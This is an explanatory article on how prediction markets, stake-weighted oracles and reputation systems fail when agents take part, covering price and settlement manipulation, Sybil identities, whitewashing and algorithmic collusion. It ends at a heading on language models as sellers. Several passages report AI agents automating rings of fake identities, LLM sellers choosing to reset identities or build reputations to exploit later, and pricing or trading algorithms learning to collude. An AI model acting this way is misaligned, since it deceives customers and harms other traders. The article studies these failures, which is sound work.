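# How markets, staking systems and reputation registries fail when agents take part: price manipulation, concentrated stake and discarded records

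## What markets, stakes and reputations are meant to do

Markets, deposits and public records of past conduct let strangers do business without a common boss. Economists and computer scientists call each participant an agent, meaning anyone or anything that acts for itself or for an owner. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence. Its principal is the person or firm that controls it and keeps what it earns.

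AI agents already trade with one another on a small scale. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that hold their own digital wallets and pay without a human approving each transaction. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, one of the schemes it surveys, two agents sign terms and the system holds the payment in escrow. A separate evaluator agent then judges the work, and the money goes to the seller or back to the buyer. According to the proposal for a later standard, agents on the same platform also made over $3 million in payments to each other with neither escrow nor verification, though nobody has audited the figure.

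Suppose a buyer wants a translation of a long technical manual. Twenty AI agents offer to do it for $400, payable in advance. The buyer has never dealt with any of them and cannot read the original language, so they may not discover bad work until weeks later, if ever. The buyer can consult a market price, demand a deposit from an agent, or look up its reputation.

### Price, stake and reputation

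The asking price is little help, because a dishonest translator can ask $400 as easily as an honest one. A prediction market is more useful. Its traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens, such as "agent A delivers an acceptable translation by Friday", and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 80 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at roughly 80 percent, which gives the person buying the translation an estimate but not a guarantee. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher or lower than the price implies can try to profit by buying or selling shares, so the price combines what different traders know.

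Market manipulation means trading, messaging or influencing events to make a price or a settlement misleading, for gain. The expense of moving a price protects it. In one common design, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, traders deal with a formula that always quotes a price. Raising a "yes" share from price p to price r costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), where the operator chooses b to set how much money it takes to move the price. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) sets b to 100 in its simulated markets. There, a push from 50 to 80 cents costs about $92, and a further push to 95 cents costs another $139.

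A seller who plans to take the $400 and deliver nothing will lose that $92, since the shares will end up worthless, but will still make a profit. Other traders may spoil the plan by selling shares they think are overpriced, and Hanson showed in theory that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate by giving informed traders someone to profit from. So a buyer who trusts the price is assuming that manipulating it, given how other traders respond, costs more than it earns.

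A stake is an amount of tokens, units of a digital currency, that a participant locks in a system. Locking tokens may give the participant votes or rewards, and the system may take the tokens as a penalty, which is called slashing. If the translator locks $500 worth of tokens and would lose them for bad work, the buyer has some security even if the translator is dishonest.

Somebody still has to decide whether the work was bad. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement, can run contracts that move money automatically, but a contract can't assess the quality of a translation. It needs an oracle, a procedure that supplies it with information about the outside world. A common kind is a vote among token holders in which each vote counts in proportion to stake. The buyer then relies either on many separate holders sharing the stake, or on the few who hold most of it wanting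 the right answer, perhaps because bad rulings would lower the value of their own tokens. Stake is concentrated when a small number of holders own enough to decide outcomes. If a translator holds a majority, it can decide the ruling on its own work, and the $500 deposit no longer protects the buyer. Stake can also be bought. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) makes this point about Steemit, a blockchain-based social media platform where a vote's weight grows with the voter's stake, so users can buy influence.

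A reputation system collects ratings of past work and shows them to future customers. The buyer may find that agent A has finished 300 jobs with few complaints, which is evidence of skill. The record also discourages A from cheating, without anyone having to lock up money, because a good record brings in later work and one act of cheating puts that income at risk. This works only if each record stays with the agent that earned it, so that a cheat can't discard a bad record and nobody else can take over a good one.

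In all three arrangements, an attack is profitable when its gain exceeds its cost plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of being penalized multiplied by the size of the penalty. The translator who spends $92 on the market to win a $400 job, for example, has $500 at stake. If the voters punish half of all cheats, the expected penalty is $250, the total cost is $342, and cheating earns the translator $58. If they punish three in four, the total rises to $467 and cheating loses $67.

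A lost reputation belongs in the sum too. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) sets the value that a cheating agent can seize today against the record it gives up and the expense of building a new identity. The re-entry cost is everything a participant loses or pays to get back to a useful position under a new identity. Where it is close to zero, a bad rating adds almost nothing to the penalty. (The sum assumes a principal who is out for money. A vandal may attack at a loss, and so may a malfunctioning program.)

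### False identities and laundered records

The buyer sees twenty offers, but fifteen of them may come from one firm. In a Sybil attack, one principal acts through many identities that appear independent. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from the identities it presents, which are all that others can see. Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, the only direct way to prove that two of them belong to different entities is to have them perform a task that one entity could not perform alone.

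To limit how many identities one attacker can hold, a system might send every identity a hard computing puzzle with a short deadline. An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still solve fifty puzzles in the time allowed and keep fifty identities. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each test and gain any number of identities. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent this, because once the attacker holds as many identities as the rules require vouchers, those identities can vouch for any number of others.

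Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks remain possible without a central authority unless all participants have nearly equal resources, the whole system tests everyone at the same moment, and more participants must vouch for an identity than there are bad participants. He thought these conditions were unrealistic in a large system. His result concerns whether an attack is possible, not whether it is profitable. Requiring a puzzle that costs $5 to solve, for example, makes each false identity cost $5. Voting by stake removes the advantage of extra identities, since ten wallets with one token each carry the same weight as one wallet with ten, but it gives wealthier participants more control over the outcome.

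False identities can also be used for reputation laundering, which means making a bad or empty record look good. The best-known form is whitewashing, in which someone abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) used the term "whitewashers" for users of file-sharing networks who did this to escape penalties. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives eBay as an example. When users changed their names, eBay attached their old feedback to the new name, but they could escape it by registering again with a new email address.

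Fake feedback is a different trick, and it works for a newcomer with nothing to hide. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) calls it self-promotion and notes that requiring proof of a real transaction does not stop it, because colluding identities can make real transactions with each other and rate them. It can also be very cheap. The ERC-8004 registries are public lists of AI agents on several blockchains, and *AgentValve* (2026) puts the median fee for a feedback record in them at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on BNB Chain.

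A cheat with some money can instead buy an identity that someone else built up honestly. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers pass their names to less skilled ones, which makes names less informative but not useless. But in a later model by Tadelis, being able to sell a name also gives owners who are about to leave the market a reason to behave well until they go.

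The remaining form is to carry a score over from unrelated work. For example, an agent with 300 good ratings for looking up weather forecasts bids to translate the technical manual. A check for forged reviews would find nothing because the ratings are all genuine, but they are irrelevant to translation. Similarly, a fee on new accounts would not affect a seller who had bought an old one.

### Measuring concentrated stake

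Studies of how widely stake is distributed often use two measures, the Gini coefficient and the Nakamoto coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all holders own the same amount to 1 when one holder owns everything. It is the sum of the absolute differences between every two holders' stakes, with each pair counted twice, divided by twice the number of holders times the total stake. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together own more than half the stake.

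In *From Concept to Measurement*, Aliyu, Kannengießer and Sunyaev (2025) calculate the Gini coefficient for five holders with 2, 3, 5, 6 and 2 tokens. The differences between holders, counting each pair twice, add up to 44, and dividing by 2 × 5 × 18 gives 0.244. The two largest holders have 11 of the 18 tokens, so the smallest majority coalition has two members. Small changes to the example can change one measure without changing the other.

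| Holdings | Gini coefficient | Smallest majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 2 | 0.244 | 2 |
| One holder has all 18, four have none | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 2 and five empty accounts | 0.622 | 2 |
| The holder of 6 uses three wallets of 2 | 0.175 | 3 |

With five holders, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.8, and Aliyu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of holders. Adding empty accounts raises the coefficient sharply without changing anyone's power. The smallest majority is a more direct measure of who can decide a vote, provided the threshold fits the system. If a third of the stake is enough to block decisions, the holder of 6 already reaches that threshold alone.

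The top and bottom rows have the same ownership, but both measures make stake look more widely spread in the bottom row because they count each wallet as a separate person. Most of the studies reviewed in *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025) did not try to link wallets with a common owner, so they probably make stake look more dispersed than it is.

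### When the participants are software

None of these attacks needs AI, but software lowers their cost, most clearly the cost of creating an identity. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reported that the site's database held 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. The site didn't limit how fast agents could be registered and had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. The average is probably misleading, since the researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own AI agent to register a million users. Registration cost next to nothing and required no deposit, so Moltbook is evidence of what happens when identities are free, and a market that charges for them could look quite different.

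An AI agent can take a job, collect the payment and open a new account in minutes, while nobody can complain until they notice the bad work. Blockchain payments are hard to reverse, which leaves little time for a slow reputation system to protect the client. *Tempting the Agent* adds that one principal can automate both creating and coordinating its identities, so a ring of accounts that praise each other no longer requires accomplices.

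Another difficulty arises even when every participant is honest and separately owned. Markets and votes improve on individual judgment because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade on two-choice questions about common misconceptions, and found a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of any two copies. N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, or about 1.4 for the ten copies. Adding more copies hardly helps, since this number can never exceed 1/ρ, and accuracy stayed flat from five agents to forty. If the translation buyer pays ten evaluators that all run on one model, it gets little more information than it would from one of them.

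Mixing models from four families helped somewhat, lowering the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The two results are hard to compare because one study scored answers right or wrong and the other measured how far each probability forecast missed. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree often without any dependence between them, so how much agreement is too much depends on how the researcher accounts for difficulty. This distinction matters less to the buyer, because a panel whose members fail together on hard questions is a poor one whatever the reason.

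### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these failures in several ways, and each supports a different sort of claim. Measurements of live systems show what participants did with real money, and blockchains make this easier to measure because anyone can read the ledger. Intentions are harder to infer, since a burst of good ratings may come from fraud or from satisfied customers. The analyst's choices can also affect the result. Ovezik and colleagues tracked Bitcoin's Gini coefficient over time, once for the 1,000 largest holders and once for all holders. The two series had a rank correlation of −0.93, so when measured inequality rose in one, it usually fell in the other.

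In a field experiment, researchers intervene in a working market. They might place trades on randomly chosen questions, for instance, and compare these with questions they left alone. Because the choice is random, they can reasonably attribute the difference to the trades. The result holds only for that market and for trades of that size, and researchers seldom have the budget or permission to try what a determined manipulator would.

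Simulations with AI agents are easy to repeat with one thing changed. Begin and colleagues compared a model before and after preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model toward the answers people prefer, and found that the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. No live market would have allowed that comparison. But in a simulation, the researcher writes the situation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question on whether an AI seller would cut its prices to gain a high reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later", and another on whether it would reset its identity to clear bad reviews. The answers show what a model picks when offered the option, but not whether it would think of the option unprompted while handling a customer's money.

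The results of a formal model depend on its assumptions, so the assumptions should be read most closely. Friedman and Resnick's analysis of free name changes assumes an accurate public history of every past encounter, which rules out fake feedback. Prost proves that, under certain conditions, gaming a set of reputation signals brings no gain. He tests a design on synthetic data but has not built the system, and he says that its effectiveness in practice remains to be established.

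## Moving prices in prediction markets: Manifold and Polymarket

Researchers have looked for manipulation on two large prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, and its users trade with tokens worth a dollar each. Manifold lets users write their own questions and runs mostly on a play currency called Mana. During the experiment described below, users could donate Mana to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar but could not turn it back into cash.

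### From price to probability

On Polymarket, anyone can lock up $1 and receive one "yes" share and one "no" share in the same question. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the two prices should add up to $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) describes how the exchange uses this to match buyers with each other. If one trader bids 60 cents for "yes" and another bids 40 cents for "no", the exchange takes their combined $1 and creates a share for each of them.

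As traders buy whichever share looks cheap to them, the price comes to rest where the money on the two sides balances. It therefore reflects what traders believe, weighted by how much each is willing to risk, and need not equal the average belief. In practice it comes close. On Manifold, events priced near 40 percent have happened about 40 percent of the time, according to figures in Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

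Manifold sets its prices by formula. In the simplest case, each market holds a reserve of y "yes" shares and n "no" shares and prices "yes" at n/(n + y). When a trader spends x on "yes", the market adds x new shares of each kind to its reserve, then gives the trader "yes" shares until the product of y and n returns to its old value. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the price is 50 cents. A trader who pushes it to 55 cents spends about 106 units of currency and receives 201 "yes" shares. If the event has an even chance, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the trader expects to lose only about 5 units. Other traders can expect to earn the same 5 units, and no more, by pushing the price back.

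People manipulate these markets in two main ways. Some trade to mislead whoever reads the price. A politician, for example, might buy shares in their own victory to look like the likely winner. Such trades lose money on average, so the trader needs to gain something outside the market. Others buy shares and then influence the event itself, or the reference price that settles the contract, so that their shares pay out. The translator from the earlier example could buy "no" shares in its own punctual delivery and then deliver late. Other traders can correct a misleading price, but they can't stop the translator this way, because a price that predicts a late delivery will turn out to be right. Insiders, by contrast, trade on private knowledge of the outcome without changing it, which usually brings the price closer to the truth. A shareholder can also try to win a dispute over what happened,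 which on Polymarket goes to a vote of token holders.

### Paying others to correct the price

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) makes the best-known argument against worrying about misleading trades. It starts from a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which orders from informed and uninformed traders arrive mixed together and nobody can tell them apart. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who has a target price and whose loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual price and that target.

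If everyone knows that a campaign wants to raise its candidate's price by about ten points, traders subtract ten points, and the push has no effect on average. But they can't correct for it exactly, because the campaign may want five points or fifteen. The part of its trading they can't predict is unrelated to the candidate's real chances, which is why Hanson, in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, calls manipulators noise traders in essence. Noise traders lose money on average to better-informed traders. The more they are expected to lose, the more others can earn by studying the question, and the additional research can make the price more accurate than it would have been without a manipulator.

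The argument requires that traders know a manipulator may be present and have a fair idea of its aims, and that somebody can find out the truth for less than the profit on offer. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an early version of the paper, also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they will take a bet of any size if its expected return is positive. Real traders have limited funds and dislike big losses. Traders must also correct the price before anyone uses it. Even under these conditions, the paper shows only that a manipulator can improve accuracy, not that one usually does.

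Laboratory experiments have had mixed results. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, gave some traders a reason to care about the forecasts that observers drew from the price. Those traders tried to manipulate the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave manipulators plenty of money and no goal other than manipulation, and found that they could destroy the information in the price and mislead forecasters. This fits the theory's conditions fairly well, since traders with small budgets can't offset a manipulator with a large one, however much they know.

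Publicity about manipulators can also make prices less useful. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports an experiment in which managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it. Hanson and Oprea's result depends on traders knowing about the manipulator, but if the people who read the price also know, they may stop using a forecast that is still good.

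### The Manifold experiment

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well a working market corrects a misleading trade. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 Manifold markets on politics, wars, AI, sport and other subjects. In each market, they chose with equal probability to buy "yes" until the price rose by five percentage points, buy "no" until it fell by five points, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

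The trades opened a gap of ten points between the average "yes" market and the average "no" market. The gap would have closed if traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day gap was 5.9 points without the 46 markets that had already settled. Most of the correction came in the first week, and it slowed sharply after that.

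Some markets resisted much better than others, as Rasooly and Rozzi found when they compared the gap after one week across different kinds of market:

| Market at the time of the trade | Gap if yes, or above the median | Gap if no, or below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the past 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
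| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Traders could check the market price against estimates on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the difference for total volume is far from significant. But all five differences are in the same direction, and the general pattern is plausible. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37 percent of the gap had closed after a week, compared with 25 percent across all markets.

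The paper's simulations suggest why a small random trade can affect the price for so long. When simulated traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, 11 of them undid about 40 percent of a five-point push, but when they judged the probability by the price alone, they undid none of it. A trader who sees 55 percent on an unfamiliar question may reasonably suppose that someone had grounds for it. The price is still believable after a five-point push, though it might not be after a much larger one.

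A follow-up in 110 markets used a Manifold currency that users could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on all six days with full data, so cash prizes on this scale did not eliminate the effect. Prices appeared to correct faster than in the main experiment, but the difference is uncertain with so few markets and mostly disappears when only recently active markets are compared.

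This counts less against Hanson and Oprea than it first seems to, because Manifold's traders had no reason to expect a manipulator and too little money at stake to make researching a question worthwhile. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move. In the worked example above, where the push costs 106 units, correcting the price would earn a trader about 5 Mana, or five cents. The experiment shows that quiet markets correct small errors slowly and incompletely, but it didn't test what happens when traders could earn thousands of dollars by trading against a rich and well-known manipulator. The finding still matters because many of the prices that people look up come from quiet markets. A determined manipulator could also trade repeatedly, which the researchers did not.

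False news is another way to mislead traders, though there is some evidence that they resist it. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2026) re-examines a Polymarket question from October 2024 about whom a television documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Four fake clues appeared during the week, including a supposed leaked email and forged closing credits. None moved prices noticeably, while most of the genuine clues did. That market drew $44 million in trading and a great deal of attention, so it is very different from a typical Manifold question.

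### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

In February 2026 Polymarket opened trading in a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new contract begins every five minutes, day and night. Polymarket settled each one with a price from Chainlink, an oracle service that combines prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines whether holders of the contract were trading Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to decide who won.

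Moving Bitcoin's price to win a bet on it can cost little compared with the amount traded. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 "up" shares, bought at 30 cents each for $3,000. Ten seconds before the close, Bitcoin is slightly below its opening price and "up" has a 30 percent chance. She buys $1.5 million worth of Bitcoin, which lifts the price, and sells it after the close, when the price has slipped back. Fees and the lower selling price cost her 0.05 percent, or $750.

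That trade loses money on its own, but if it raises the chance of "up" from 30 to 68 percent, the expected payout on her shares rises from $3,000 to $6,800. After subtracting the cost of the shares and the $750, she makes $3,050 on average. The strategy makes money on average whenever the number of shares multiplied by the rise in probability exceeds the cost of the Bitcoin trade. Here she needs about 2,000 shares to break even, and traders exchange about 105,000 in a typical five-minute period.

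The size and cost of the Bitcoin trade are invented for the example, but the probabilities are close to real ones. Dai and colleagues found that a side priced at 30 to 40 cents won 29 percent of ordinary periods and 68 percent of periods with an unusually large late Bitcoin trade in its favor.

The study compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before any such contracts existed and after the five-minute contract launched. Net order flow, the difference between buying and selling by traders who want to trade immediately, was 50 percent higher after the launch in the final ten seconds of the period, relative to the rest of the period. Price movements in those seconds were 15 percent larger. About a tenth of the final movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. Traders who act on real news usually move a price permanently,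 so the reversal suggests that some of the buying and selling had another purpose.

The timing alone might be a coincidence. A better test is whether the late trading appears in periods when it could change the result. In about 6 percent of periods, the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents shortly before the close. The late jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

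To see who gained, the researchers flagged the 10 percent of periods in which late order flow was largest relative to the same period's normal flow. They did not use the contract's price or outcome to flag periods. In flagged periods where one side's market odds were at least 90 percent and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for sides with the same odds in ordinary periods.

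In the flagged periods, over about two months, 821 digital wallets made $8.2 million. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and professional market makers, who quote prices to both buyers and sellers, lost $0.6 million. The same wallets roughly broke even in other periods.

These totals are weaker evidence than the price data. The researchers picked the 821 wallets for having traded in at least five flagged periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Some of the 243,000 wallets would pass that test by luck, and lucky wallets would also break even everywhere else. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that a ledger cannot record intentions. So $8.2 million is a fair measure of what the winners took, but some of them may not have manipulated anything.

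Hedging is another possible explanation, since a market maker that has sold many "up" shares could buy Bitcoin to protect itself and accidentally push the price up. The researchers reply that a hedger would buy gradually as its exposure grew, while these purchases came in one burst at the end. There is also very little to hedge when one side is almost certain to win, because small movements in Bitcoin then hardly change the contract's value, yet late trades overturned many of these nearly certain results.

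In the paper's formal model, manipulation also harms ordinary traders who never deal with the manipulator. Bitcoin dealers learn that a late buyer may be pushing the price up to profit from a contract, so they treat late purchases as weaker evidence of Bitcoin's value and raise their prices by less. If Bitcoin has dipped and honest buyers then arrive, the price recovers less than it should, and "up" pays less often. In one example, an ordinary trader pays 50 cents for an "up" share that wins 47 percent of the time.

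Bitcoin's price also becomes less informative in this model, the opposite of what Hanson and Oprea found, even though the manipulator again adds noise. One reason is that the number of informed traders is fixed, so her losses on Bitcoin don't attract more of them. She also takes the place of other traders in the last moments before the close. In the real market the price does correct, but part of the correction comes in the ten seconds after the contract has paid out.

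### Changing how the contract settles

Dai and colleagues considered two remedies, a longer contract and a settlement price averaged over time. A longer contract gives Bitcoin more time to drift from its opening price, so fewer contracts finish close enough for a late push to decide the outcome. In their model, if informed traders place 30 percent of orders, a push of fixed size can change the outcome in 46 percent of cases after two ordinary orders, 15 percent after ten and 7 percent after twenty. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled on the same kind of price, fits this prediction. Late order flow rose by only 7 percent when the contract closed, with no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price and no reversal.

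Polymarket announced a switch to averaging on July 30, 2026, about two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. From August 14, it settled the five-minute contract on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. If holding the price up for the whole minute cost six times as much, the trader in the example would spend $4,500 to gain $3,800. She would profit again with more than about 12,000 shares, so averaging makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

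The researchers compared 79 days before the change with 79 days after it:

| | Single price | 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Late order flow, compared with 2025 | +30% | +13% |
| Upsets of 90% favorites when a large late trade opposed them | 27% | 2.5% |
| Upsets of 90% favorites in ordinary periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected wallets in flagged periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

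Part of the drop in upsets would have happened even if nobody had changed their behavior, because any late movement in Bitcoin, honest or not, counts for less in an average. The disappearance of the profits is also weak evidence, as the earlier totals were, because lucky winners would have stopped winning too. The change in order flow is stronger evidence. Before the switch, late order flow still jumped about three times as much in close finishes as elsewhere. Afterward, the researchers could detect no difference. Traders had apparently stopped pushing the price where it was no longer profitable, and there was little sign that they had spread their pushes over the full minute instead.

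Similar contracts are spreading. The American exchange Kalshi lists fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver, and US regulators have approved yes/no options on the Nasdaq-100 stock index. Those options are much harder to manipulate because they run for at least a week and settle on a closing auction that pools many traders' orders.

### What automated traders correct

Programs do a large share of the trading on Manifold and probably on Polymarket too. The clearest measurement of their earnings is for arbitrage, which means buying and selling related things at inconsistent prices for a nearly certain profit. If "yes" costs 55 cents and "no" costs 42, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. In a market with several candidates, the "yes" prices should also add up to $1, and a trader can profit when they don't.

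Saguillo and colleagues examined Polymarket trades in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025 and estimated that arbitrage made $39.6 million in profit. About $10.6 million came from "yes" and "no" prices on the same question, and $29 million from sets of outcomes within the same market. Combinations of different markets on the US election made less than $100,000. The ten most profitable accounts made $8.2 million in total, including $2 million that the top account made in 4,049 transactions.

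The study describes the biggest accounts as bot-like because they traded so often, which is a reasonable inference but not proof that they were automated. Its method also counts any matching purchases by one account within about an hour as arbitrage, so it will include some people who bought "yes", changed their minds and bought "no". The study did not examine whether any of the trading programs used AI models.

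The $39.6 million shows that traders quickly exploit prices that contradict each other, but it is weak evidence on whether they correct manipulation. Suppose a manipulator pushes "yes" from 50 to 60 cents while "no" stays at 50. An arbitrage program can create a pair of shares for $1 and sell them for $1.10, and it will keep doing so until the prices add up to $1 again. The prices could then settle at 60 and 40 cents, and the program would gain nothing by moving them back to 50 and 50. If the manipulator's purchase raises "yes" and lowers "no" by the same amount, the program has nothing to exploit.

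A program that corrects manipulation needs its own estimate of the probability and enough money to trade on it. Some traders on Manifold may well run such programs, yet more than half of the average push to a price there remained after two months. AI models could make these estimates cheaper. But models tend to share errors, so many of them might make the same wrong correction, and trading programs can also learn to collude.

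Arbitrage probably helped the manipulators in the Bitcoin contracts. Chainlink's price draws on many exchanges, but arbitrage traders keep those exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so a manipulator can move the combined price by trading on Binance alone.

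## AI traders and pricing agents in simulated markets

The traders who moved Bitcoin's price to win Polymarket contracts presumably did so deliberately. A program's behavior is harder to predict if its owner only tells it to make money. Researchers have studied this in simulated markets, mostly looking for collusion, in which competitors compete less and earn more at the expense of customers or other traders. In a few experiments, they studied misleading messages and data instead.

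### How pricing algorithms learn to punish

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them $1 each, and 1,000 customers a day buy from one of them or from neither. If each shop sets its most profitable price given the other's price, each charges about $1.47 and earns $222 a day. This is the Nash equilibrium, which these experiments treat as the competitive level. If both charge $1.92, each earns $337. But then either shop can undercut the other by dropping to $1.66, which earns it $410 that day and leaves the other with $202.

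The high price can last if a shop that undercuts it later loses more than it gained. If both shops charge $1.47 on the day after the cut, the shop that cut its price earns $115 less than it would have at the high price, which is more than the $73 it gained from the cut.

The example uses the demand formula from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues let algorithms set the prices. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged last period and a column for every price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price after that pair of prices.

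In each period the algorithm finds the row for last period's prices and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random, which happens less and less often as learning goes on. It then updates the cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much future profit counts.

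The last term allows punishment to develop. After one algorithm cuts its price to $1.66, both move to a row they would not otherwise have reached. If the rival's table has a low price in that row, the algorithm that cut its price earns little in the following periods, and its estimate for cutting falls. Once that estimate is below the one for staying at $1.92, the algorithm stops cutting. This happens without a programmed threat or any communication between the algorithms.

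Calvano and colleagues checked this by forcing one algorithm to cut its price after learning had finished. The other algorithm cut its price too, and both prices then rose gradually back to the high level. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the test in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found that the rival's cut was 1.3 times as large as the original one, and that the algorithm that cut its price first lost money.

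However, Q-learning often needs millions of periods to learn. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer algorithm that could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of simulations, it learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. For a shop that changes its prices every hour, 50,000 periods is still almost six years. This kind of collusion is more plausible where prices change every few minutes, or where a firm first trains its algorithm in a simulation.

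### Two routes to collusion in securities trading

Traders can collude too, by trading less on what they know. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends Albert Kyle's model, which Hanson and Oprea also used, to several informed speculators who trade repeatedly alongside noise traders.

Suppose an asset is worth $1 more than the market expects and two speculators know it. In a simple version of the model that Tran and Yu use, competing speculators each buy 71 shares. This raises the price by 67 cents on average, so each makes about $24. If they collude and buy only 53 shares each, the price rises by 50 cents and each makes $26.50. A speculator who cheats by buying 80 shares makes $30 and leaves the other with $20. Collusion makes the price less informative, since the price moves half of the way to the asset's true value instead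 of two-thirds.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning algorithms and found two ways in which the algorithms came to trade less than competing speculators would.

One way relies on the threat of heavy trading. The algorithms can't see each other's orders, but they can see the last price and what the asset turned out to be worth. If the price moved strongly toward the true value, somebody probably traded heavily, and the algorithms respond by trading heavily too. After a mild price movement they trade lightly, which produces another mild movement. This works only when there is little noise trading and plenty of investors who ignore short-term news, because otherwise the price is a poor guide to what the other algorithms did.

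The other way is a shared learning error and involves no threats. If an algorithm places a large buy order just as the noise traders are buying, the price overshoots, the algorithm loses a lot, and its estimate for large orders drops. It then stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. If the noise traders are selling instead, the algorithm makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it keeps placing large orders until experience corrects the mistake. As a result, only underestimates last, and large orders suffer most because noise affects them most. Every algorithm ends up trading lightly, and they all earn more because of it.

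Dou and colleagues call the threats "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Both reduce liquidity and make prices less accurate, and both weaken as the number of speculators grows. Noise undermines the threats but makes the learning error worse. Hiding past prices from the algorithms would presumably prevent the threats but not the learning error.

Tran and Yu's evidence points more to the learning error than to threats of punishment. Their Q-learning traders went 86 percent of the way from competitive trading to a full cartel. When the researchers forced one trader to trade more heavily, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Algorithms that valued only the current period, and so had no reason to fear later punishment, traded even more lightly. The effect disappeared when the algorithms could also update their estimates for orders they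 had not placed. In a market with little noise, where Dou and colleagues expect threats to work, the rival responded, but too weakly to stop deviating from being profitable.

### Language models as sellers

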